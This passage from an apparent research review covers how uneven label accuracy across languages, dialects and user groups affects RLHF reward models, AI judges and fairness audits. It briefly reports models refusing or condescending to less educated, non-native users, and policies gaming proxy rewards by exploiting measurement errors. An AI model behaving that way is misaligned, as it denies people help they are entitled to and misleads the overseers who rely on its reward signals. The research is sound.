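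A bonus for every Ukrainian answer would cancel out in training as long as the policy always replied to Ukrainian prompts in Ukrainian. A reward model that failed to detect bad Ukrainian answers would score them closer to good ones, so training would do less to remove them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a policy might also learn to switch languages to earn more reward, but they didn't train one to test this.

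The paper describes accuracy as uniformly high across languages, but one reward model in its results was right on 97% of chat items in English and 56% in Hebrew, barely better than chance. This drop in accuracy is a much more direct sign of poor measurement than a difference in average scores.

### Do AI judges agree with people?

Developers also use AI judges in place of human raters, so it matters whether the judges agree with people equally well in every language. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) compared an AI judge with people who marked answers as correct or incorrect, and the judge agreed with them on 80.3% of the answers. On one benchmark, the judge accepted the same share of answers as the human raters in English and Korean, but its share was 11 percentage points lower than theirs in Chinese and 14 points lower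 in Hindi.

Here the judge was too strict in Hindi, whereas Zhou and colleagues found unusually high scores for Hindi. Both results may be right, because checking a fact and rating an answer's quality are different tasks. But this comparison used only about 50 answers per language, so the Hindi gap is roughly seven answers. Only one person rated each answer, with versions of the question in their own language and in English to help, so the ratings may be less reliable for answers in languages the raters know less well. The totals in English and Korean could also match because mistakes in both directions cancelled out.

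AI judges can also give different verdicts on the same question and answer in different languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) found that verdicts were less consistent in low-resource languages, and that neither larger models nor multilingual training solved the problem.

Researchers often use such judges without much checking. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed a large archive of language-technology papers. Of the 650 that mentioned AI judges, only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. According to the survey, researchers in these settings tended to trust the judges too much, and most studies relied on a single judge.

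### Does preference training widen the gap?

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied what preference training does by comparing several public models before and after it. They tested base models (trained only to predict text), versions fine-tuned on example answers, and versions that had also gone through preference training.

In one test, language models had to name the secret word in a game after reading a transcript of one player giving hints and the other guessing. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The base models got only 5% to 8% of the words right, with little difference between dialects. Fine-tuning one of them on example answers raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. Preference training had much smaller effects. It significantly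 improved one model's results for American English and made no significant difference to another's.

So most of the measured gap appeared before preference training began. But the base models scored so low that they could already have had a gap that didn't show, because a model that can't yet follow the instructions will fail in every dialect, however well it understands the players.

Yang's results suggest that some differences arise earlier in training. For all nine base models, AAL text was harder to predict than standard English with the same meaning. Yang didn't train any models, so the study can't show how much each stage adds to the gap in finished models.

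The test by Ryan and colleagues also provides little evidence about human raters. In every model they could compare before and after preference training, the preferences came from GPT-4. They also tested Llama 2 Chat, which was trained on human preferences, but Meta has not released the version that preceded this training.

In other languages, performance seemed to depend heavily on the examples used for fine-tuning. All four finished chat models got worse at answering questions in Bengali. One of them, Tülu 2, improved in most of the languages tested, and 13% of its fine-tuning examples were non-English. But only 71 of its more than a million examples were in Bengali. The decline in Bengali seems to come from too few examples rather than inaccurate feedback.

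A chatbot doesn't always adopt the biases of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit that invite opinions about countries, such as which has the best flag, and had the Starling reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking closely matched American public opinion, as measured by a 2023 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.85). But the chatbot trained with this reward model still ranked countries much as its base model did, probably because such questions rarely came up in training.

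### Who gets worse answers?

Finished models do answer less accurately when problems are written in AAL. Yang gave eight of them the reasoning problems in both dialects, and all eight did worse in AAL, with or without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in standard English and 88.0% in AAL. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama solved 55.9% and 50.2%.

Unfamiliar spelling alone probably doesn't explain this. In a related test of smaller models, AAL lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. But we can't tell from benchmark scores how real users are affected. Many AAL speakers may write to chatbots in mainstream English, and Mire and colleagues cite research in which people described changing how they speak to get better results from language technology. Speakers who do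 this may get equally good answers, but only with extra effort.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on the same multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the person asking, which varied. On questions about common misconceptions, all three were less accurate for people described as less educated or as non-native English speakers. On science exam questions the differences were smaller, and for GPT-4 they were not statistically significant.

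Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% of questions that came without a biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language. The other two models refused no more often than usual.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that RLHF is partly responsible. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs, and a model could learn to give people like them less accurate answers. That would be measurement bias, but the researchers tested only finished models, so their results don't show whether the bias came from feedback or from earlier training.

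The experiment may have caused some of the effect. Some of Claude's replies imitated a strong accent, as if the model had taken the biography for a character to play. A language model wrote many of the biographies, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge may be caricatures. The models are also several generations old, so the figures don't describe today's chatbots.

### Is there a link between better feedback and larger gains?

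No study seems to have measured how accurate the feedback is for different groups, trained a model on it, and then checked which groups' answers improved most. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) comes close to the first step. It reports how often its reward signal picked the better answer in five languages: 71% in English, 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish.

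Even if a model trained on this signal improved most in English and least in Spanish, the accuracy of the signal might not be the reason. The languages also differ in how much text the model has already seen and how good its answers were before this training. A fairer test would vary the accuracy of the feedback within one language and keep everything else the same. It would also need Spanish speakers to judge the final answers, because an AI judge that handles Spanish poorly could miss the improvement.

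## How can unequal measurement be detected?

An evaluation that relies on the same sensor, raters or clicks used in training repeats their errors, so a system can look equally good for two groups while serving one of them much worse.

Suppose a chatbot answers tax questions, and its developers count an answer as a success if the user accepts it. The chatbot is right 80% of the time for group A and 60% for group B. People in group A accept all the right answers and reject all the wrong ones. People in group B accept all the right answers and half of the wrong ones, perhaps because they are reading in a second language.

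| | Answers accepted (proxy) | Answers correct (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 80% |
| Group B | 80% | 60% |

The developers cannot detect the difference from acceptance data, however much they collect. They would have to ask an accountant to check the answers. Guerdan and colleagues observe that researchers usually test decision-support software against whatever labels their data already contain.

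Faulty labels can also hide a disadvantage for the group with better measurements. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example in which all of group A's labels are correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. They require a classifier to accept the same share of qualified people in each group. According to the recorded labels, it accepts 50% of qualified people in both groups, but it actually accepts 50% in A and 67% in B. Without the requirement, it would have accepted all qualified people in A and the same 67% in B, so the requirement harmed A without helping B.

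### Rising scores from meaningless labels

To test how easily developers could overlook bad labels, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's HH dataset after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 0% to 50% of the comparisons, chosen at random. With 10% swapped, accuracy on the test comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

Wu then had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. As the number of answers grew, the winning score rose for every reward model, even the one trained with half the labels swapped, which left no information about preferences in them. This would happen with any scores, because the highest of 64 tends to be larger than the highest of two. A reference reward model, trained on the original labels, scored the choices of the model trained on half-swapped labels no higher than random ones.

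The damage did show in the reward margins. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller reward model's average margin, and swapping 33% halved the larger model's. But a developer who sees a small margin doesn't know how large it would have been with clean labels. Wu found that statistical tests could detect the swaps, but only with several retrained models or a reference known to be clean.

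An audit therefore needs some information from outside the training data. The checks below start with the cheapest.

### Count who is in the data

A developer can count the people, prompts and comparisons in the data for each group and compare these counts with the makeup of the system's users. The count should include people who started rating and dropped out.

The test data need the same check. *MixDPO* (2026) warns that overall measures of alignment give more weight to frequent comparisons, so they can mask differences between subgroups. Suppose A supplies 95% of the test comparisons and B supplies the other 5%. If the reward model gets 80% of A's comparisons right but only 60% of B's, its overall accuracy is still 79%.

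Counting can reveal that a group is missing, but not whether the records of those present are accurate.

### Ask the same question twice

Asking people to judge the same items again helps estimate how noisy their labels are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* hid returning participants' earlier choices so that nobody could simply copy them. An audit would measure how often people repeat their choices, separately for each group. If members of group A match their own earlier choices 82% of the time and members of group B 54.5%, the implied label accuracies are 90% and 65%.

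Asking raters to explain their choices is a poor substitute. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of these comparisons, they were shown the answer they had rejected, told it was the one they had chosen and asked to justify it. In 91% of these cases, the written justification didn't mention the switch, though some people may have noticed and said nothing.

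Repeating questions to the same rater can't detect a consistent bias, because a rater who always guesses what is popular will give the same answers each time. Repetition also can't distinguish careless choices from weak preferences. The model by Liu and colleagues, which estimates precision from a rater's characteristics, can separate the two only if the researcher fixes part of the precision formula in advance.

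### Compare with a better measurement

The EXAKT study paired each oximeter reading with an arterial blood sample. Developers of a chatbot could pair users' ratings with an expert's check of the facts, or with a follow-up a month later on whether the advice worked. The average difference in each group between the ordinary and reference measurements estimates the bias for that group.

The sample should include answers that nobody complained about, since in the tax example B's problem lies among the answers its members accepted. It should also cover both good and bad answers, because bias can depend on the true value, as it does with oximeters.

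The reference labels used to test a system can contain errors too. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped some of the test labels while leaving the trained classifiers unchanged. In an income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the test labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. The smaller group's figures changed more than the larger group's in every dataset, so an audit that relies on faulty labels can create an apparent gap or distort a real one.

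For matters of taste, there may be no clearly better measurement. A long interview probably reveals more about what someone wants than a click does, but nobody can check the interview against the person's true preference.

### Test the reward model on each group

A developer can next check how often the reward model correctly predicts each group's choices. The test should use people who didn't supply training data, because a reward model can learn individual habits. *PEBS* (2026) reports 64% accuracy on comparisons by 278 PRISM participants whose choices the researchers kept out of training.

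The remaining 36% is not all the reward model's fault, because the test labels contain mistakes. If the two kinds of mistake are independent,

measured accuracy = true accuracy × label accuracy + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − label accuracy)

Suppose the reward model's true accuracy is 90% for both groups, but the test labels are 90% accurate for A and 65% accurate for B. The model's measured accuracy will be 82% for A and 62% for B, and the 20-point gap will be due entirely to the difference in label accuracy. If the reward model has instead learned a bias that B's raters share, its measured accuracy for B will be too high.

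Good calibration is also weak evidence of good labels. Calibration here means that an answer scored 1 point above another wins about 73% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models kept performing about as well until 30% to 40% of the training labels were wrong. On one dataset, flipping 30% of the labels cut the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because it made an overconfident reward model less confident.

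Margins respond more to noise, but a small margin can also reflect a mild preference.

Developers who use AI judges should test them by group as well. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model can replace a human rater, and notes that a model can pass even if it doesn't match a smaller group's judgments. It proposes running the test within each group, which requires several ratings from that group for every item.

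### Change only the dialect

Parallel texts, like those in the dialect and translation studies, express the same content in different dialects or languages. They require no data about real users and can show that a reward model treats two groups' language differently.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the demographic details in a prompt and scored identical answers under both versions. The reward model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt described someone white or male. Such a bonus cancels out in training. But the reward model also favored answers tailored to the demographic details, which does affect training because it changes which answer scores higher.

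*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs of replies with the same content in different varieties of English. In all ten model families tested, training had shifted these probabilities toward matching prestigious spelling and away from matching stigmatized varieties. An audit of the finished chatbots' ordinary replies would have missed this shift, because those replies adapted little to any user's variety.

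Differences in average scores need careful interpretation. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) measures unfairness by dividing the largest difference between groups' average scores by the overall average. If two groups average 2 and 1, the result is 0.67. Adding 10 to every score would reduce it to 0.09 without changing how the reward model trains a policy.

Parallel texts can't show how often real users write in each dialect, or whether they want answers in it.

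### Retrain with different data

A developer can find out how much a group's data matter by changing them and training the model again. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, using ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was 4.7 points, and women's ratings reduced toxicity by 3.4 points more than men's. These results show that the choice of raters changes a model's behavior, but they don't show whether one group's ratings were more accurate or the groups wanted different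 things.

Deleting some of a group's labels to see how the result changes can give a wrong estimate of the group's effective weight. Suppose groups A and B want opposite answers and supply 5,000 labels each. A's labels are 90% accurate and B's are 65% accurate, so 62.5% of all labels match A's answer. Deleting 1,000 of A's labels lowers this share to 59.4%, and deleting 1,000 of B's raises it to 65.6%. The two changes are equal, so someone using this test would wrongly conclude that the groups have equal influence.

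Replacing the labels with coin tosses works better because it keeps the total number of labels the same. Replacing 1,000 of A's labels lowers the share by 4 points, while replacing 1,000 of B's raises it by 1.5 points. The sizes of these changes are in the ratio 8 to 3, which is the true ratio of A's influence to B's.

Retraining a large model many times takes a lot of computation. Adebayo and colleagues avoid this by estimating mathematically how changing a single training label would affect a group's calibration. Their derivation assumes that training is simpler than it is for a large neural network, so a developer would need to check some of the estimates by retraining.

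### Plot reward and benefit for each group

To find out whether a system is optimizing harder for the people it measures best, developers can track both groups during training. At regular intervals they would save a copy of the policy, have it answer prompts from A and B, and record two figures for each group: the proxy reward, and the benefit according to a reference measurement. The tax chatbot might produce these results:

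| Stage of training | A: accepted | A: correct | B: accepted | B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Middle | 85% | 85% | 85% | 61% |
| End | 90% | 90% | 90% | 62% |

Correct answers rise by 10 points for A and only 2 for B, even though the acceptance rate, which the developers use to measure improvement, rises by 10 points for both groups. Each extra point of acceptance therefore comes with a full point of benefit for A but only a fifth of a point for B.

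If B's proxy reward also rose more slowly, that would suggest training was doing less for B even as measured by the proxy. If B's proxy reward rose while its benefit fell, that would suggest the policy was exploiting errors in B's measurements.

The comparison requires a benefit scale that means the same thing for both groups. Starting points also matter, since a group that starts near 100% has little room to improve. Developers shouldn't use the reference to decide when to stop training, because they would then be optimizing for its errors too.

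*Better Call Reward* shows curves of proxy reward and accuracy during training for a single population. Between steps 15 and 45, the legal model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 test cases fell from 50% to 33%. Ryan and colleagues compared accuracy for American, Indian and Nigerian English before and after training, but did not plot it against proxy reward. No published study seems to have drawn both curves for each group.

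### The decisive experiment

Even a clear difference between the curves wouldn't prove that measurement caused it, because B's questions might simply be harder. To rule this out, a researcher would have to change the accuracy of one group's labels and nothing else:

1. Choose two groups with equally plentiful and accurate training labels, and set aside a reliable reference for the final test.
2. Train a reward model and a policy on the original labels.
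3. Flip about 31% of B's training labels at random, which lowers their accuracy from 90% to 65%, and train both again.
4. Restore B's labels, flip 31% of A's, and train again.
5. Repeat every run several times with different random starting points, and measure both groups' benefit against the reference.

Step 4 separates the effect of noise from other differences between the groups. If noise causes the disadvantage, the disadvantage should move to A when the noise is moved there.

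The experiment should cover groups that want opposite answers, groups that want the same answers, and groups whose prompts are easy to tell apart, because noise should have a different effect in each case.

No published study seems to have done this for RLHF. Wu and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* both flipped labels throughout their datasets rather than in one group. Brodkey and colleagues varied the noise in everyone's comparisons at once and measured the outcome for the worst-served group. At every noise level, their method of tailoring answers to groups beat methods that treat everyone alike. On one dataset, the worst-served group did slightly better with some noise than with none.

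Two experiments on classifiers have come closer, though neither trained a policy to maximize a reward. Adebayo and colleagues flipped training labels at the same rate in every group, and found that flipping even 5% of labels could significantly change the results for the smaller group. They suggest that the smaller group has too few correct labels left for the classifier to learn from. Wang and colleagues used different error rates for different groups, and showed on real data that fairness rules which ignore such errors can make a classifier both less accurate and less fair.

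Random flips may also be too mild a test. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins, the reward model lost nearly all of its signal, but swapping the 30% with the largest margins did much less harm. People probably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, so the experiment should include label noise concentrated there.

### How many comparisons are enough?

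Small differences in accuracy take a lot of data to detect. Suppose a reward model is right 80% of the time for A and 76% for B. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of comparisons needed in each group is about

7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.04² ≈ 1,700

The 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. Halving the difference to 2 points would raise the requirement to about 6,500.

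Parallel texts, which express the same content in different dialects, require fewer examples than separate samples because each item serves as its own control. If changing the dialect makes the reward model's verdict go from right to wrong on 8% of items and from wrong to right on 4%, about 590 pairs are enough to detect the difference.

Noisy test labels have the opposite effect. With labels that are only 80% accurate, the 4-point difference would look like 2.4 points, and the researcher would need about 6,000 comparisons per group.

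The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent, but several choices by one person are not. The test set in *PEBS* has 5,402 comparisons, or about 19 per person. If choices by the same person have a correlation of only 0.05, the test set is equivalent to about 2,800 independent comparisons. A group making up a tenth of the participants would have 28 people and the equivalent of about 280 independent comparisons, far too few to detect a difference of 4 points.

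Large differences in noise are much easier to find. If people in one group give the same answer 82% of the time when a comparison is repeated, and people in another group do so 54.5% of the time, about 45 repeated comparisons per group, each by a different person, would usually be enough to detect the difference.

### Does the same question work the same way for everyone?

Psychologists have long tested whether questionnaires treat people alike. A question has *measurement invariance* if people with the same true value have the same chance of giving each response, whatever group they belong to. A common model is

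response = starting level + sensitivity × true value + random error

A different starting level in one group is measurement bias. The pig experiment suggested that oximeters have a different fault, lower sensitivity on dark skin, where they registered smaller changes. A larger random error in one group is noise. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes accept a weaker form of invariance, which requires only the sensitivities to match.

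*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which checks a questionnaire one question at a time. It compares people from two groups, A and B, who have the same total score. If, at one total score, 80% of group A and 67% of group B answer "yes" to the question, the odds are 4 to 1 and about 2 to 1, a ratio of about 2. The procedure combines these ratios across all total scores, and a combined ratio far from 1 suggests that the question works differently in the two groups. But if every question understates B equally, the total does too, and the procedure will not detect the problem.

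*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used a related method to test nine language models as raters of hate speech. The models answered ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments, on a scale that the researchers had calibrated with human raters. The researchers estimated whether each model applied a different threshold to comments about each of 14 groups. Of the 126 differences, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their general strictness would predict, and most rated comments about gay people as hateful less readily.

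With so many comments, even small differences can be statistically significant, and the human raters who set the scale may have been biased themselves. The study also shows that agreement among models is not enough to establish that they measure well. The models agreed well about whether comments called for violence, but they used the steps of that rating scale in an illogical order.

Human raters can fail such tests too. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that older and younger people answered hate-speech questions in different patterns. Standard invariance tests need several questions about the same thing, but preference datasets often record a single choice. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) offers a method that works with single ratings and lets the spread of responses differ by group.

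### How wrong would the labels have to be?

When no reference exists, *sensitivity analysis* can show how much a conclusion depends on the labels being right. The researcher assumes a maximum share of wrong labels, then calculates the best and worst results that would still fit the data.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in group B have a recorded illness, a model finds 80 of them, and up to 5% of all labels, or 50, could be wrong. The measured detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 53% to 100%. In the worst case, 50 patients whom the model classified as healthy are ill, so it found only 80 of 150. In the best case, the 20 patients it seemed to miss were never ill, so it found every ill patient. If every recorded illness is known to be real, the range narrows to between 53% and 87%.

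*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this calculation. The researcher draws a diagram of what causes what, sets a limit on the errors, and adds anything else known about them. The paper applies this method to a model trained on a well-known income dataset to satisfy equalized odds, a rule that requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. With at most 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing from the data, the model could violate the rule as severely as is mathematically possible.

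That is a worst case, which real errors are unlikely to match. But across 14 datasets, small errors often made fairness results uninformative. Demographic parity, which doesn't use the labels, was again the least affected.

### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Checks that compare groups of users require knowing who is in each group, and many datasets don't record this. PRISM asked its 1,500 participants for personal details, and 1,391 gave complete answers. The other 7% may differ, so an audit should report their results separately instead of dropping them.

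Some developers could guess people's groups from their names or writing, but wrong guesses make differences between the groups look smaller. Suppose the reward model is right 80% of the time for group A and 70% for group B. If a fifth of the people labeled as A belong to B, and a fifth of those labeled as B belong to A, the measured figures will be 78% and 72%. Guesses based on writing also miss people who speak a dialect but write to chatbots in standard English.

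Collecting personal information creates a privacy risk, especially when it concerns disability, religion or sexuality. A developer could reduce this risk by asking for the information only in a voluntary study, having an outside auditor hold it, and publishing only totals. Very small groups remain difficult to study, because a result for three people may identify them, while combining them with others may hide unequal measurement. Parallel texts avoid the privacy risk because they require no personal data.

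Members of a group also differ from one another. Ali and colleagues measured how well raters within each group agreed about toxicity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, so the average for women or for conservatives describes many members badly. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that how well choices reflect stable preferences depends on the task, the content and the rater, so a single noise estimate for a whole group is too crude.

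Software can search for poorly served people without a preset list of groups. *FairTree* (2026) looks for such subgroups and separates a model's errors into bias and variance. It builds on methods from psychology that repeatedly split people by their characteristics into groups for whom a test seems to work differently. Such a search might find that the reward model fails older people who write in Hindi, even if it works well for older people and Hindi speakers in general. But someone who tests 100 subgroups at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms, so any subgroup found needs a second test on new data.

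## What reduces the gap, and at what cost?

The most dependable remedy is to improve measurement where it is worst. For a chatbot, this means collecting more labels, or more accurate ones, from the groups whose labels are noisiest. A developer who knows how accurate a group's labels are can also correct for labeling errors afterward, but the correction takes a lot of data.

### The price of noisy labels

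Suppose each member of a group prefers either a short answer or a long one, the group's labels have accuracy a, and mistakes are equally likely in both directions. The share of the group that really prefers the long answer is then

true share = (recorded share − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

If accuracy is 65% and 56% of the labels favor the long answer, the true share is 0.21 / 0.30, or 70%. Dividing by 0.30 also more than triples any chance error in the recorded share. With n labels and a recorded share of p, the variance of the estimate (the square of its typical error) is

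variance = p(1 − p) / (n(2a − 1)²)

When everyone in the group prefers the same answer, p equals a. Reducing the typical error to 5 percentage points then takes 56 labels if they are 90% accurate and 1,011 if they are 65% accurate, or 18 times as many. If the group is evenly divided, it takes about 7 times as many labels at the lower accuracy.

With a fixed budget, improving precision for one group reduces it for another. If groups A and B have these two accuracies and a developer splits 1,900 labels evenly between them, the typical error is 1.2 points for A and 5.2 for B. Giving B 1,800 of the labels brings both errors to about 3.7 points.

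Making B's labels more accurate can be more cost-effective than collecting more of them. Raising accuracy from 65% to 75% cuts the number needed from 1,011 to 300. In Community Alignment, translating the instructions or redesigning the software that older raters struggled with might have achieved something like this, but no published study seems to have measured how much such changes help. The alternative is to have many people judge the same pair. If B's raters agree on what they want and make independent mistakes, matching the accuracy of one label from A takes a majority vote of 17 of them.

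### Correcting mistakes with a few clean labels

Developers rarely know the accuracy of their labels, but they can estimate it from a small set of *clean* labels, which they get by having experts check some answers or by asking people repeatedly. *CleanRM* uses such a set to correct feedback on single answers, such as likes. For each answer, it estimates the chance that a good answer gets a bad label (μ) and the chance that a bad answer gets a good one (ν). It then replaces the recorded label, 1 for good or 0 for bad, with

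corrected label = (recorded label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

When the two error rates are equal, this is the rescaling formula above. At 65% accuracy, a good label becomes 2.17 and a bad one becomes −1.17. Neither number is a possible label, but over many answers they average out to the right value.

The method estimates the error rates by adjusting them until its corrected labels are as close as possible to clean labels on similar answers. The reward model then trains on a loss with the same correction. The proof that this works assumes that the estimated rates are right and add up to less than 1 for every answer.

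In tests on three datasets, the researchers kept 5% of the labels clean and added simulated noise to the rest. Models trained the ordinary way explained 38% and 65% of the variation in the true labels on the first two datasets, and on the third they did worse than always predicting the average. Models trained with CleanRM explained 48%, 80% and 34%. Assuming a single error rate for all answers reduced those figures to 42%, 69% and 10%, so a developer who corrects everyone's labels by the same amount would lose much of the benefit. The researchers didn't compare groups of people.

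Extra clean labels helped very little when 5% of the labels were wrong and much more when 15% were. The group with the noisiest labels therefore needs the most clean ones, but a developer who checks labels at random will check few from a small group. Suppose a developer checks 950 of group A's labels and 50 of group B's. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of B's labels, a, runs from 52% to 78%. The correct multiplier for B's labels, 1 / (2a − 1), is 3.3, but the estimate could be from 1.8 to 28. Checking 500 labels from each group would narrow this range to between 2.6 and 4.6 and keep the estimate of A's multiplier close to its correct value of 1.25.

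The method compares B's feedback with clean labels on similar answers. If nearly all of those labels come from A, it may also treat B's real preferences as mistakes where they differ from A's.

The same is true of methods that learn how much weight to give each training example. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) calculate how a small change in each example's weight would affect a reward model's performance on a trusted target set, then adjust the weights to improve it. They applied this method to 155,577 comparisons from a public website where people compare chatbots, using science, mathematics and coding questions as the target. It reduced the error measure on new questions of that kind by 15%. The method should favor whoever the target set represents, so a developer who leaves B out of that set may give B's examples less weight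 than before.

### Modeling how the record goes wrong

A developer with no clean labels may still know something about how the errors arise. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, show how to build this knowledge into a model. One of their examples is diabetes, which goes undiagnosed in about 29% of uninsured Americans who have it and 16% of insured ones. If 140 in every 1,000 people in each group have diabetes, the records will contain about 99 cases per 1,000 uninsured people and 118 per 1,000 insured people.

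Their model treats the severity of each person's diabetes as a hidden quantity. People have the disease if their severity is above zero, but they get a diagnosis only if it passes a higher threshold, which is higher still for the uninsured. The researchers couldn't infer these thresholds from the diagnoses alone, so they calculated them from published estimates of undiagnosed diabetes.

The survey also measured blood sugar, so the results could be checked. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and including insurance status made this worse for the uninsured. The measurement model predicted risk about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. It classified 86.2% of people correctly, compared with 85.8% for the ordinary models. The gain is small because most people don't have diabetes.

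The model assumes that nobody gets a false diagnosis and that the published figures apply to the people in the survey, and researchers can't test either assumption with the data. In a second example, a simulation of crime and arrests, researchers can learn only the total association between neighborhood and arrests from the records, not how much of it comes from crime and how much from policing. When the researchers gave the model the wrong relationship between neighborhood and crime, its errors again varied by neighborhood. Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis when such assumptions are uncertain.

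Using a person's membership in a protected group to make a prediction may violate American law against treating people differently on that basis. Even where it is legal, a correction made for a whole group can be wrong for individuals in it, as with correcting oximeter readings by race.

### Training for the worst-off group

Accurate labels don't help a developer choose between groups that want different things. *Max-min training* makes that choice by maximizing the reward of the worst-off group. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first sort raters into groups by their choices and train a reward model for each group. At each step, they calculate every group's average reward under the current policy, then update the policy to raise the lowest average.

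A single reward model can be unfair to a minority. When two groups of simulated raters were the same size, the model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%.

With GPT-4 as the judge, answers from the max-min policy beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. An ordinary policy trained on equal amounts of data from both groups won 56% and 52% of the time. But the test had only 50 prompts, so the 8-point difference between the policies for the second group amounts to about four prompts.

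When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with different group sizes, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before max-min training came close to treating the groups equally. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and its error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. The reward model for a group with 1% of the data will therefore have about ten times the error of a model trained on everyone's data.

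Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, uses everyone's data to learn which features of an answer matter to people, and uses each group's data only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. The table shows the minority's average score on two tasks, writing movie reviews and solving math problems.

| Minority share of the data | Reviews: separate models | Reviews: shared features | Math: separate models | Math: shared features |
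|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math. Sharing features recovered much of the loss when the minority was small, but on math, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%. Both groups wanted concise reviews and correct math, which made them well suited to sharing. The researchers generated the preferences from formulas and added no labeling mistakes, so the results show how sharing affects coverage but not how it affects noise.

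### Why a worst-group rule can chase noise

Max-min training compares rewards across groups, and noisy labels shrink a group's rewards. Suppose everyone in groups A and B wants correct answers, but labels are 90% accurate for A and 65% accurate for B. A right answer might then score 1.10 for A and 0.31 for B, and a wrong one −1.10 and −0.31. Even if all of B's answers are right, B's average reward is only 0.31. A's average passes this once about 64% of its answers are right. Max-min training then optimizes only for B, even though B's answers are already all right and more than a third of A's are still wrong. B's reward can rise further only through errors in its reward model.

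This example fits a theorem by Mukherjee and colleagues. They prove that max-min training treats as worst off the group whose ideal policy spreads its probability most evenly over the possible answers. Weak preferences make a group's ideal policy more even, and so do noisy labels, though Mukherjee and colleagues don't discuss noise.

The zero point of the reward scores matters here, though it makes no difference in ordinary RLHF. Adding 1 to all of B's scores would make B look better off than A, so a developer has to choose a common starting point, such as each group's average reward before training.

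A small group can also look worst off by chance. If ten groups are equally well off but the estimate for one has five times the error of the others, that group will look worst off about 38% of the time, instead of the 10% it would if all the errors were equal. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, halving the gap between groups multiplies the data sufficient to identify the worst-off group by 16.

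### A floor under everyone's benefit

A less extreme option is to maximize the average benefit while keeping everyone above a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this minimum a *welfare floor* and prove that it works like giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. On their scale, zero is the benefit a person would get from a model that chose between two answers at random.

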